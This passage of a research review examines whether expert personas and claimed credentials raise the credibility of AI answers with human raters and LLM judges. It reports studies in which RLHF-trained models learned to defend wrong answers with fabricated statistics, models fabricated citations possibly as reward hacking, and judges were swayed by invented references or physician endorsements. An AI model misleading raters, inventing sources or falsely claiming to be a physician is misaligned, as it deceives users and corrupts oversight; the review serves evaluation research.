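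The exact size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Every participant was told that the author was either a physician or a chatbot, so the 0.36 points may partly reflect distrust of chatbots rather than extra trust in physicians. The researchers also kept only people who passed several checks, including naming the supposed author correctly, which reduced the sample from 2,484 to 978 people who had been told "physician" and 476 who had been told "chatbot". If the groups started out equal, people who forgot or disbelieved the chatbot label were excluded more often, and the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

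The text made more than twice as much difference as the supposed author. Readers trusted ChatGPT's answers 0.82 points more than the physicians' answers under either label. Eleven assistants who did not know who had written each answer rated the answers on thirteen features. They found ChatGPT's answers more structured, more reassuring and much less rushed, but equally low in medical jargon. Technical vocabulary therefore can't explain why readers preferred ChatGPT's answers. This matters for role prompts because terminology is one of the main things an expert role adds.

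The physicians' answers may have been a weak comparison, since doctors on such forums are volunteers. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, makes this point about a similar experiment that used another forum, adding that those doctors were probably trying to be useful rather than thorough.

A title can also make human strangers more persuasive. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, showed 180 people from 27 countries medical posts in the style of the social network X. Posts raised readers' trust in a medical statement significantly more when the poster's display name included "Dr." or "MD". The researchers estimated that readers moved 18% of the way toward full trust when the poster was a "Dr.", and hardly at all when the poster had no title.

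Neither a medical background in the poster's profile nor a link to a scientific source had a significant effect. These comparisons could have missed modest effects, but the contrast suggests that readers respond more to a short, prominent title than to details that would help them check it. Li and colleagues also simulated a network that included malicious accounts and found that stopping these accounts from posing as experts mattered more than reducing their number, but they did not test false posts on people.

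### A physician's name on an inaccurate answer

Only one of these experiments, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), varied both the claimed source and the accuracy of the answer. The researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them. Four physicians judged the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then selected 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 written by doctors.

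In one experiment, 96 people rated a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing the sources. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the accurate AI answers averaged 4.26, the less accurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. Readers also called 87% of the less accurate AI answers valid, so they were willing to accept poor advice even without a credential attached.

Another 100 people were told at the start that all the answers they saw came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by an AI. The labels had little effect on most ratings. But people trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more when they believed a doctor had written them. For the less accurate answers, the label had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.49).

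Shekar and colleagues conclude that the extra trust appears only when a trusted source is paired with an accurate answer. If so, a doctor's name does not make bad advice more believable. However, a significant result for one group of answers and a nonsignificant result for another do not prove that the label affects them differently. Proving that requires comparing the two effects directly, and only about 33 people saw each label.

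The accuracy categories are also imprecise. An answer counted as less accurate if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so the group contained doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and another part of the study suggests that this knowledge can affect experts' judgments. Physicians who knew the sources rated the AI answers as less accurate, weaker and less complete than the doctors' answers, while a separate panel that did not know the sources found no significant difference. The two panels were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who uses physicians to decide which answers are correct should hide the source from them.

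### Why an AI's "As a physician" is a different claim

Readers who believe that a physician wrote an answer can reasonably infer that the writer went to medical school, has treated patients and could lose a license for dangerous advice. This inference was reasonable in Ruben and colleagues' experiment, even though the belief was sometimes false. Readers can't infer any of this when a program they know to be an AI writes "As a physician".

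Readers might take the sentence as a loose way of saying that the system has medical training. It would then work like the "AI nurse" label, which did not make advice more credible than ChatGPT's. They might see it as a false statement and trust the answer less. Or they might conclude that they are talking to a human doctor, in which case the 0.36 points in Ruben and colleagues' experiment would be a reasonable guide to its effect.

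The last response is quite possible where nothing else on the page identifies the speaker as an AI. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. None of those answers came from a model presenting itself as a doctor. Such a model would presumably be even harder to recognize and, as Diep found, might not disclose that it is an AI even when asked about its background.

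The effect of "As a physician" therefore depends on what the reader already believes about the speaker. An experiment on the phrase should show participants the same answer with and without it, both in a window clearly marked as an AI and in an unmarked one. It should also ask them afterward whom they thought they were talking to. None of these studies did this.

### How far the claim holds for each treatment

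| What changed | Who tested it | Were any answers known to be poor or wrong? | Support for higher credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers believe a human medical professional wrote the text | Ruben and colleagues (1,454 people), Li and colleagues (180), Shekar and colleagues (100) | Only in Shekar and colleagues' test | Strong, except for inaccurate answers |
| An AI has a professional label, and readers see its advice | Landrum and colleagues (1,502) | No | None on average |
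| An AI has a professional label, and readers see no answer | Liu and Zhang (491) | No answers shown | Moderate, but for attitudes and perceived risk |
| A chatbot imitates the user's own doctor | Hwang and colleagues (11) | No | Very weak |
| A chatbot has "Dr." in its name | Sen and Lee (120) | Yes, but only from the untitled chatbot | Unclear |
| A chatbot promises expert guidance | Cox and colleagues (234) | No | Weak |
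| A chatbot uses an authoritative style | Genç and colleagues (360) | No | Little, and only tested on charity appeals |

The claim that expert personas raise credibility is well supported only when readers think the expert is human. The experiments behind it don't show what happens when readers know they are dealing with a chatbot. In the best experiment on known chatbots, a professional label brought no benefit. In the closest test of a claim of expertise made in the text itself, credibility rose modestly, but the gain may have had little to do with expertise. The phrase "As a physician" could plausibly raise a chatbot's credibility a little, lower it, or have no effect.

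None of these experiments tested a role prompt that the reader never sees. Such a prompt could still affect credibility, because readers responded more strongly to how an answer was written than to the name attached to it. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Readers favored structured, unhurried answers, which an expert role may encourage, but the same role also tends to make answers less clear. To find out, researchers could generate answers to the same questions with and without the role prompt, remove any claims to a credential, and ask people how far they trust each answer.

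## Whether human raters approve more wrong answers

Nobody appears to have asked raters to accept or reject right and wrong answers with and without a claim of expertise. The closest evidence is from a small labeling test by Shekar and colleagues, in which a doctor's name raised trust only in the accurate answers, but the test measured trust rather than approval.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. Some experiments varied both correctness and a feature of the presentation other than an expert persona, such as confidence or personality. Others show how easily people accept a wrong answer when it comes with a good argument.

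### "Plant experts agree"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, came close to testing this question, but they varied confidence rather than credentials. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some answers contained a serious mistake. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, the wrong physics answer multiplied two numbers it should have divided, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

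Participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), correct answers averaged 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628. The difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, but it is only 0.16 standard deviations, and the average wrong answer scored well above the midpoint of 3.

About four-fifths of the participants also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, which was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a change in wording. The confident plant answer began with "Plant experts agree", and the confident drug answer used "widely accepted" to describe the dose. The unconfident versions included advice to double-check or a note that sources disagreed. Participants rated answers with a high-confidence sign 3.77 for accuracy on average and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62, a difference about as large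 as that between true and false answers.

Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between confidence and correctness, so there is no sign that the confident versions helped right answers more than wrong ones. Judging by the published spread of the ratings, this comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.11 points, nearly as large as the effect of confidence itself. The effect on wrong answers could therefore have been noticeably larger or smaller than the effect on right ones.

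These figures do not isolate the effect of an expert persona. The average covers four kinds of sign, and only the wording for one topic mentioned experts, who were outside authorities rather than the chatbot. The analysis also compared high confidence with low confidence, so the gap may come from warnings that lowered the ratings. When the researchers compared each kind of sign with no sign, they found no significant difference in perceived accuracy.

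### When people do catch the mistake

Participants in another study were much better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 adults, most of them in Germany, Britain or Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of judgments of the accurate answers and 23% of judgments of the inaccurate ones. Their trust was also 2.0 points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong.

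The false approval rate depended heavily on the question. Only 11% of participants accepted the bad advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted the bad advice about the headache.

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, tone made little difference, possibly because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. This is the best evidence against the idea that a confident manner easily gets a wrong answer approved, but it isn't very strong. The study did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, everyone read the answers in the same order, and no clinician checked which answers were accurate.

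Two differences in design could explain why these participants caught so many more mistakes than Warren and colleagues' participants did. These participants read three answers about each complaint, so a bad one could stand out, whereas Warren and colleagues showed each person only one. The mistakes may also have been easier to recognize, since many people know roughly what to do about heartburn but few know the right dose of labetalol. If so, a credential can influence raters most on questions whose answers they cannot check, which are also the questions where they most need help.

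### Wrong answers with better arguments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that raters can become worse at spotting errors, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after the training. In the main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a second task, student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

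For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

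| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models' accuracy hardly improved. With the second reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

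Training made the models better at defending their wrong answers. Before training, a response might begin with arguments for one option and end with arguments for the other, which exposed the mistake. Afterward, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the model supported it with fabricated statistics. The models' wrong programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that raters wrote.

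The false approval rates show that the way a model presents and supports wrong answers can raise their approval by 18 to 24 percentage points, but the experiment included no expert personas or claimed credentials. The size of this effect does not apply to them, because fabricated statistics give a rater a reason to believe the answer itself, while "As a physician" only gives a reason to believe the speaker.

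### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The code usually gave the model only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Under these conditions, the model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

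The researchers then switched to a newer model that could read the full passages, and gave those passages to both it and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. In another run, they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on the model used as well as on the missing text.

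A reply from Wen and colleagues appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Some raters do lack that time, but the original paper presented the training as a standard procedure and did not mention either restriction.

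The critique makes it much less likely that ordinary RLHF would have had such a large effect, but nobody has overturned the finding about human raters. The raters had the full passages and still approved far more wrong answers when the arguments were better. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human raters, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. The raters' behavior is also the part of the study more relevant to concerns about expert personas.

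### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people grow suspicious of a model that has failed several times only when they learn which answers were wrong.

In the most informative of the four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of them with an AI adviser. For the first four, the adviser argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. For the fifth, the researchers picked a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, and others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct. The table shows how often students gave up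 their right answer on the fifth question.

| The adviser's record on the first four questions | After a conversation | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and students were told so | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, and students were told so | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, but students had no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, but students had no feedback | 48% | 16% |

When students got feedback, an adviser with a bad record lost most of its influence. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times about as often as one that had been right every time (the difference between 48% and 38% is not significant). People who score answers for training are often in the same position as the students without feedback, because nobody later tells them which of the answers they approved were wrong. When Warren and colleagues revealed that an answer was incorrect,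 trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

Comparing conversations with hints comes closer to measuring an approval bonus, since both recommended the same wrong answer. Across all conditions, students adopted it 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But the conversations contained arguments, so they differed from the hints by more than a change of tone or a title. The researchers also instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make false statements, which a normal chatbot's developer would not do. They did not vary any claim of expertise.

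Students could partly tell right advice from wrong. On the first four questions, when they had no feedback and the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them in 81% of conversations if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With hints, right advice had no such advantage (25% when right, 32% when wrong). Students apparently spot some wrong answers when the adviser has to argue for them, but a credential gives raters no argument to examine.

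An earlier experiment suggests that even a verdict without an explanation can sway people. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans how strongly they believed ten statements about health. A supposed AI fact-checker then labelled each statement likely true or likely false, and was wrong half the time. More than half of the people who saw this verdict without an explanation moved their rating toward it. The share is higher than for Jones and colleagues' hints partly because any movement counted, whereas the students had to abandon an answer they were almost sure of.

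Hiring professionals as raters might not solve the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided how much of a drug to give simulated patients, some of whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' beliefs about the AI's reliability made no difference.

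### Preferring the worse adviser

A persona can also change the quality of advice and people's opinion of it in opposite directions. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), participants played investors with particular goals, discussed four stocks with a chatbot, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to buy them. The researchers then compared each ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

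In one part of the study, 31 people used both an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one. Their rankings correlated less with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser (0.12) than after they talked to the conscientious one (0.26), yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 versus 4.89 on a seven-point scale). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to skip over an investment's drawbacks, while the conscientious one expressed more uncertainty. Several participants described the extroverted adviser as clear and assertive and the conscientious one as less confident.

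The difference between 0.12 and 0.26 could well be noise, since each ranking had only four stocks and the researchers report no significance test for it. Emotional trust was significantly higher for the extrovert only among people whose goals both chatbots had understood reasonably well. Ratings of the advisers' competence were practically the same, so the study doesn't show that people mistook the extrovert for the greater expert. The study varied the advisers' personality but not their professional expertise.

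The other part of the study is better evidence that people can't judge the advice they receive. It compared a chatbot that knew the investor's goals with one that didn't. When the first chatbot had recorded those goals correctly, people's rankings correlated 0.48 with the expert's, against 0.11 for the second, a significant difference. But participants rated the two chatbots' knowledge of the stocks almost equally, at 5.86 and 5.81. If better advice doesn't raise an adviser's ratings, they must depend on something else, and the adviser's manner is an obvious candidate.

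However, higher trust does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss with an AI or another person how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Participants rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy, but the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI and £28.30 after talking to a person, not a significant difference. The two kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same amounts, so trusting one more gave people no reason to donate differently. The task also had no right answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether people approve wrong answers.

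### The experiment that is missing

A direct test needs four versions of the answer to each question: right and plain, right with a claim of expertise, wrong and plain, and wrong with the same claim. The researchers should add the claim to finished answers by hand and show each rater only one version per question. Raters should judge each answer right or wrong and get no feedback until the end. A fifth and sixth version, one right and one wrong, could open with an irrelevant sentence as long as the claim, to check that any effect comes from the credential and not from a friendlier or longer opening.

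These invented figures illustrate what such an experiment might find. One group of raters judges 1,000 plain answers, 600 of them right, and a similar group judges the same answers with "As a physician" added.

| | Plain | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **600 right answers approved** | 480 (80%) | 528 (88%) |
| **400 wrong answers approved** | 160 (40%) | 208 (52%) |
| **All answers approved** | 640 (64.0%) | 736 (73.6%) |
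| **Wrong answers as a share of those approved** | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| **Correct verdicts** | 720 (72.0%) | 720 (72.0%) |

The claim leads raters to approve 48 more right answers and 48 more wrong ones. The false approval rate rises from 40% to 52%, so a user shown a wrong answer is considerably more likely to accept it. This effect is easy to miss because the raters' accuracy does not change and the share of wrong answers among those approved rises by only about three points.

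### More lenient or less discerning

Raters could approve more wrong answers because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they have become more willing to approve any answer. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. It assumes that the rater forms an impression of how correct each answer is and approves the answer if that impression is above some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with a higher average for right answers.

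The distance between the curves, written d′, measures how well the rater tells them apart:

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A second quantity, c, measures how strict the rater is:

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers approved) + z(share of wrong answers approved)]

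A rater with no leaning has a c of 0, and a lenient rater has a negative c. For the plain answers in the example, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and c is −0.29. With the claim of expertise, d′ is 1.17 − 0.05 = 1.12 and c is −0.61. The claim makes the raters much more lenient but hardly changes their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

This also explains why the wrong answers gained 12 points and the right ones only 8. The claim moved both groups by about the same distance along the scale of impressions, roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Many of the wrong answers were close to the threshold, where a small push changes the verdict, whereas most of the right answers had already passed it. An approval bonus that treats all answers alike can therefore help the wrong ones most. (The calculation can't show whether the claim made each answer look better or made the raters demand less, because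 both would produce the same verdicts.)

Wen and colleagues' raters changed in a different way in at least one case. With the reward model based on judgments of arguments, approvals rose by 6.0 points but rating errors rose by 15.6. If the model's accuracy stayed about the same, errors could rise more than approvals only if raters also rejected more right answers. Leniency alone would not cause that, so these raters had become less discerning. A developer can ask lenient raters to be stricter, but that doesn't help raters who can no longer tell which answers are wrong.

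### How large the experiment would have to be

The researchers would need about 270 independent judgments of wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 40% to 52%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. This is a modest number, given that Jones and colleagues recruited 420 people for a single experiment.

Judgments from the same rater are not independent, however. Some raters approve nearly everything, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment each from ten people. If every rater judges ten wrong answers and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.1, the number required rises to about 510 per condition. Using only a handful of questions creates a similar problem, because an effect might be specific to those questions.

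Showing that the claim helps wrong answers more than right ones would be much harder. In the example, the claim raises approval of wrong answers by 4 points more than approval of right ones. Detecting that difference would take about 3,700 judgments of each of the four versions, far more than a study of 100 people is likely to supply. The false approval rate alone is still enough to decide whether the claim is safe.

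### From approval to training

When raters choose between two answers instead of approving them one at a time, we can use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how an approval bonus affects their choices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a right answer scores 1 point higher than a wrong answer to the same question when neither includes a claim of expertise, and that adding such a claim raises either answer's score by 0.8 points.

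| Who claims expertise | Right answer's lead | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 1.0 | 27% |
| Only the wrong answer | 0.2 | 45% |
| Only the right answer | 1.8 | 14% |
| Both answers | 1.0 | 27% |

When only the wrong answer claims expertise, raters pick it nearly half the time. When both answers claim it, the bonus cancels out and raters choose as if neither did. If all four combinations are equally common, raters pick the wrong answer 28% of the time, barely more often than when neither answer claims expertise. A developer who tracked only how often raters picked the right answer would see nothing unusual, but the reward model would still learn to add 0.8 points for a claim of expertise from the pairs where only one answer makes it.

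The effect of training depends on which answers the language model can write. Suppose first that it has only two answers to a question, a right one without the claim and a wrong one with it, and that both are equally likely at the start. Training as strong as in the earlier ibuprofen example (β = 4) lowers the chance of the wrong answer from 50% to 31%. Without the bonus, the same training would lower it to 2%.

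If the model is instead equally likely to write any of the four versions, training at the same strength again reduces wrong answers to 2%, because right answers can get the bonus too. But the share of answers that claim expertise rises from 50% to 96%. In this case the raters' bias toward credentials makes the model claim expertise much more often, but does not make it less accurate.

The first case is more dangerous for accuracy, and it requires the claim to appear more often with wrong answers than with right answers to the same question. That could happen if a model tends to add credentials when its other support is weak, but nobody appears to have measured this. The second case harms users. They normally read one answer at a time, with no plain version beside it, so nothing offsets the bonus. If users react like the raters in the earlier example, they will accept 52% of the remaining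 wrong answers instead of 40%.

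## Whether automated judges give credit for claimed authority

Automated judges, language models that score or compare answers, now do much of the rating that people once did. Developers use them widely for benchmarks and for building reward models, as *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Persona studies rely on them too. For example, Hu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores came from an automated judge, as did Xiao and colleagues' finding that expert roles add depth and reduce clarity. If such a judge gives credit for claimed authority, a role prompt can raise an answer's score without improving the answer. Because a single judge often scores every answer in a study, its bias does not average out as the biases of many human raters might.

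*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians' assessments before using it to compare medical models. But good overall agreement does not rule out a bias toward authority. If 2% of the answers in the check include a claimed credential, a judge could be wrong about all of them and still agree with the physicians 98% of the time.

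### Citations, endorsements and self-claims

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the man on lisinopril that daily ibuprofen is safe. The answer could cite a medical textbook, real or invented. The judge's prompt could include a senior physician's endorsement of the answer. Or the answer could open with "As a physician", which is self-presented expertise.

A citation points to evidence that someone could look up, and an endorsement adds the opinion of someone other than the writer. The phrase "As a physician" adds neither, and it is false when a model writes it. A judge could therefore easily give credit for a textbook reference and none for the claim to be a doctor.

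Researchers often use "authority bias" as a general name for giving credit to claimed authority, but in their studies the term usually covers only citations and endorsements. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), for instance, applies it to answers that refer to research, standards or named experts. A study that reports authority bias in judges has therefore probably not tested answers that claim to come from a doctor.

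### A fake citation in the weaker answer

An early measurement comes from Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, who tested six judges for twelve kinds of bias. For authority, they took 150 pairs of answers from collections of user preferences and asked each judge to pick the better one. Another model then added an invented source, such as a book with an author and page number, to the weaker answer, and the judge chose again. The citation did not make the answer any better, so an unbiased judge should have given the same verdict both times. Ye and colleagues call the share of unchanged verdicts the robustness rate:

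Robustness rate = pairs with the same verdict before and after the change / all pairs

Models can also change their verdicts at random, so the researchers had each judge repeat unchanged comparisons. The table compares the two rates.

| Judge | Same verdict when nothing changed | Same verdict after the fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
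| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

ChatGPT changed its verdict in about a third of the pairs, far more often than it did at random. GPT-4-Turbo's one-point difference is well within the margin of error, which is about six points for 150 pairs. Citations given as web addresses had less effect than book references or quotations.

The robustness rate counts every changed verdict, including any in which the judge switched away from the answer with the fake citation, so it can't show how often the citation helped an answer. Ye and colleagues do describe cases in which the judge's explanation gave the fake source as a reason for preferring an answer.

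These judges are old. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 comparisons and found very little preference for longer answers, a bias that worried researchers in 2024. Fake citations, however, still affect newer judges.

### Right answers against invented references

Yin and colleagues published a harder test in October 2026. They built 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. In each pair, the correct answer was plain, and a language model had added fabricated citations, the names of institutions and scholarly vocabulary to the incorrect one. The judge had to pick the correct answer.

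The table shows the share of pairs in which it did. The last column comes from a companion test, also built from TruthfulQA, in which the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones tentative.

| Judge | Wrong answer has invented references | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% |

With invented references, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 pairs, and Gemma 4 did no better than chance. Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same pairs before the rewriting, so the table does not directly show how many mistakes the references caused. But the judges made few mistakes in the companion test, so they could evidently identify most of the correct answers. The references, or the vocabulary that came with them, probably caused most of the errors.

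The test can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of that vocabulary. It also includes something like an endorsement, since one sample citation credits a claim to a "Dr. Smith at MIT". Warning the judges about such cues reduced their errors but did not eliminate them.

Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its own verdicts for bias. The judges typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, yet still described their original verdicts as unbiased. They could therefore detect a fake source, but this did not reliably affect their verdicts.

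### Whether credit for citations teaches models to invent them

If judges favor cited answers without checking the sources, training on their preferences could lead models to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, which only continue text, and others had been turned into assistants by further training, called post-training. Each model answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine.

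When the prompt asked for citations, the share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. A request for a longer answer that didn't mention sources raised it only to about 45%. In the base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to 1%, partly because base models often ignore such requests and cite nothing. (A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked.)

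Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of an answer's citations and never checked whether the sources existed. Given 3,600 pairs of answers from a base model and its post-trained version, it preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time, mainly because that answer cited more. The base model cited something in 5% of its answers and the post-trained version in 76%, so this result is unsurprising. It shows that a judge that only counted sources would reward the models that fabricate more, but it doesn't show that the reward models developers use work this way.

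The timing of the increase in fabrication suggests that judges did not cause most of it. Fabrication rose most during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no judge scores its output. It rose further during preference training, but by much less. Naboulsi concludes that rewarding citations is a possible but unproven cause, and that models simply following the prompt could explain the same results.

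### A professor or a physician agrees

Most experiments on endorsements have models answer questions rather than judge answers. They are still relevant to judging, because a model that abandons a right answer when an expert disagrees may also approve a wrong answer that an expert supports.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested eleven openly available models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each model received every question once without an endorsement and eight more times with a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". The endorser had one of four ranks, such as high-school student, undergraduate, graduate student or professor, and supported either the right answer or a wrong one.

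The table shows the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. With no endorsement, it scored 54.3%.

| Who endorsed an answer | The endorser was right | The endorser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

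A physician's wrong opinion lowered the model's accuracy by 35.6 percentage points, to below the 25% expected from guessing. It also made the model's probabilities more concentrated, so the model was more confident even though more of its answers were wrong. A first-year student's wrong opinion lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. Surprisingly, the same student's right opinion lowered it by 12.7 points, possibly because the model became less likely to choose whatever a beginner recommended.

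Rank had a large effect in law as well. Gemma-3-12B scored 46.0% on law exam questions without an endorsement. Its score fell by 14.7 points when an undergraduate law student endorsed a wrong answer and by 39.7 points when a senior legal counsel did. In algebra, though, the DeepSeek model's score fell nearly as much when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer (20.9 points) as when a professor did (22.8).

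Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the endorser. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 18.1 points on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a *wrong* answer. Mammen and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters, which any added line can shift. The same method produced odd scores in Hu and colleagues' tests of personas. Mammen and colleagues did not test an irrelevant line or an unattributed endorsement. Comparing one rank with another avoids most of this problem, because the rest of the line stays the same. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was still 24.4 points lower when a physician endorsed a wrong answer than when a first-year student did.

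Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible to claimed authority as other models. But a test that reads the answer letters directly doesn't let a model write out its reasoning first, so it can't show whether reasoning would have helped.

A model that gets about half of its medical questions right would usually do better to defer to a real physician. But a judge's task is to check the answer, which it fails to do if it simply adopts the endorser's opinion.

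Mammen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by changing the models' internal activity. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per field in different styles, including a professor's and a high-school student's, without naming either. They then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the styles. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer to a new question, subtracting this difference from the model's activity brought its accuracy back toward normal. Adding it made endorsements from low-ranking people more persuasive.

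The difference came from writing style alone, but removing it weakened the effect of a job title, which suggests that models represent an expert's writing style and title in overlapping ways. If so, a role prompt that makes an answer sound professional might influence a judge even when the answer claims no credential, though Mammen and colleagues did not test this. They report results only for wrong endorsements, and the same adjustment could make a model ignore a physician who is right.

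*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found similar deference in four models. The models followed answers attributed to human experts more than those attributed to other language models, even when the experts were wrong.

### An expert role for the model itself

A judge's own persona might also matter, since evaluation prompts often tell the judge that it is an expert. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*. They gave eight models medical exam questions along with a false claim that other physicians had rejected the correct answer. They varied whether the prompt called the model a "medical assistant AI" or a "medical expert AI", whether it described the physicians as experienced or inexperienced, and whether it said they had "ruled out" the answer or thought it "might not"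 be right.

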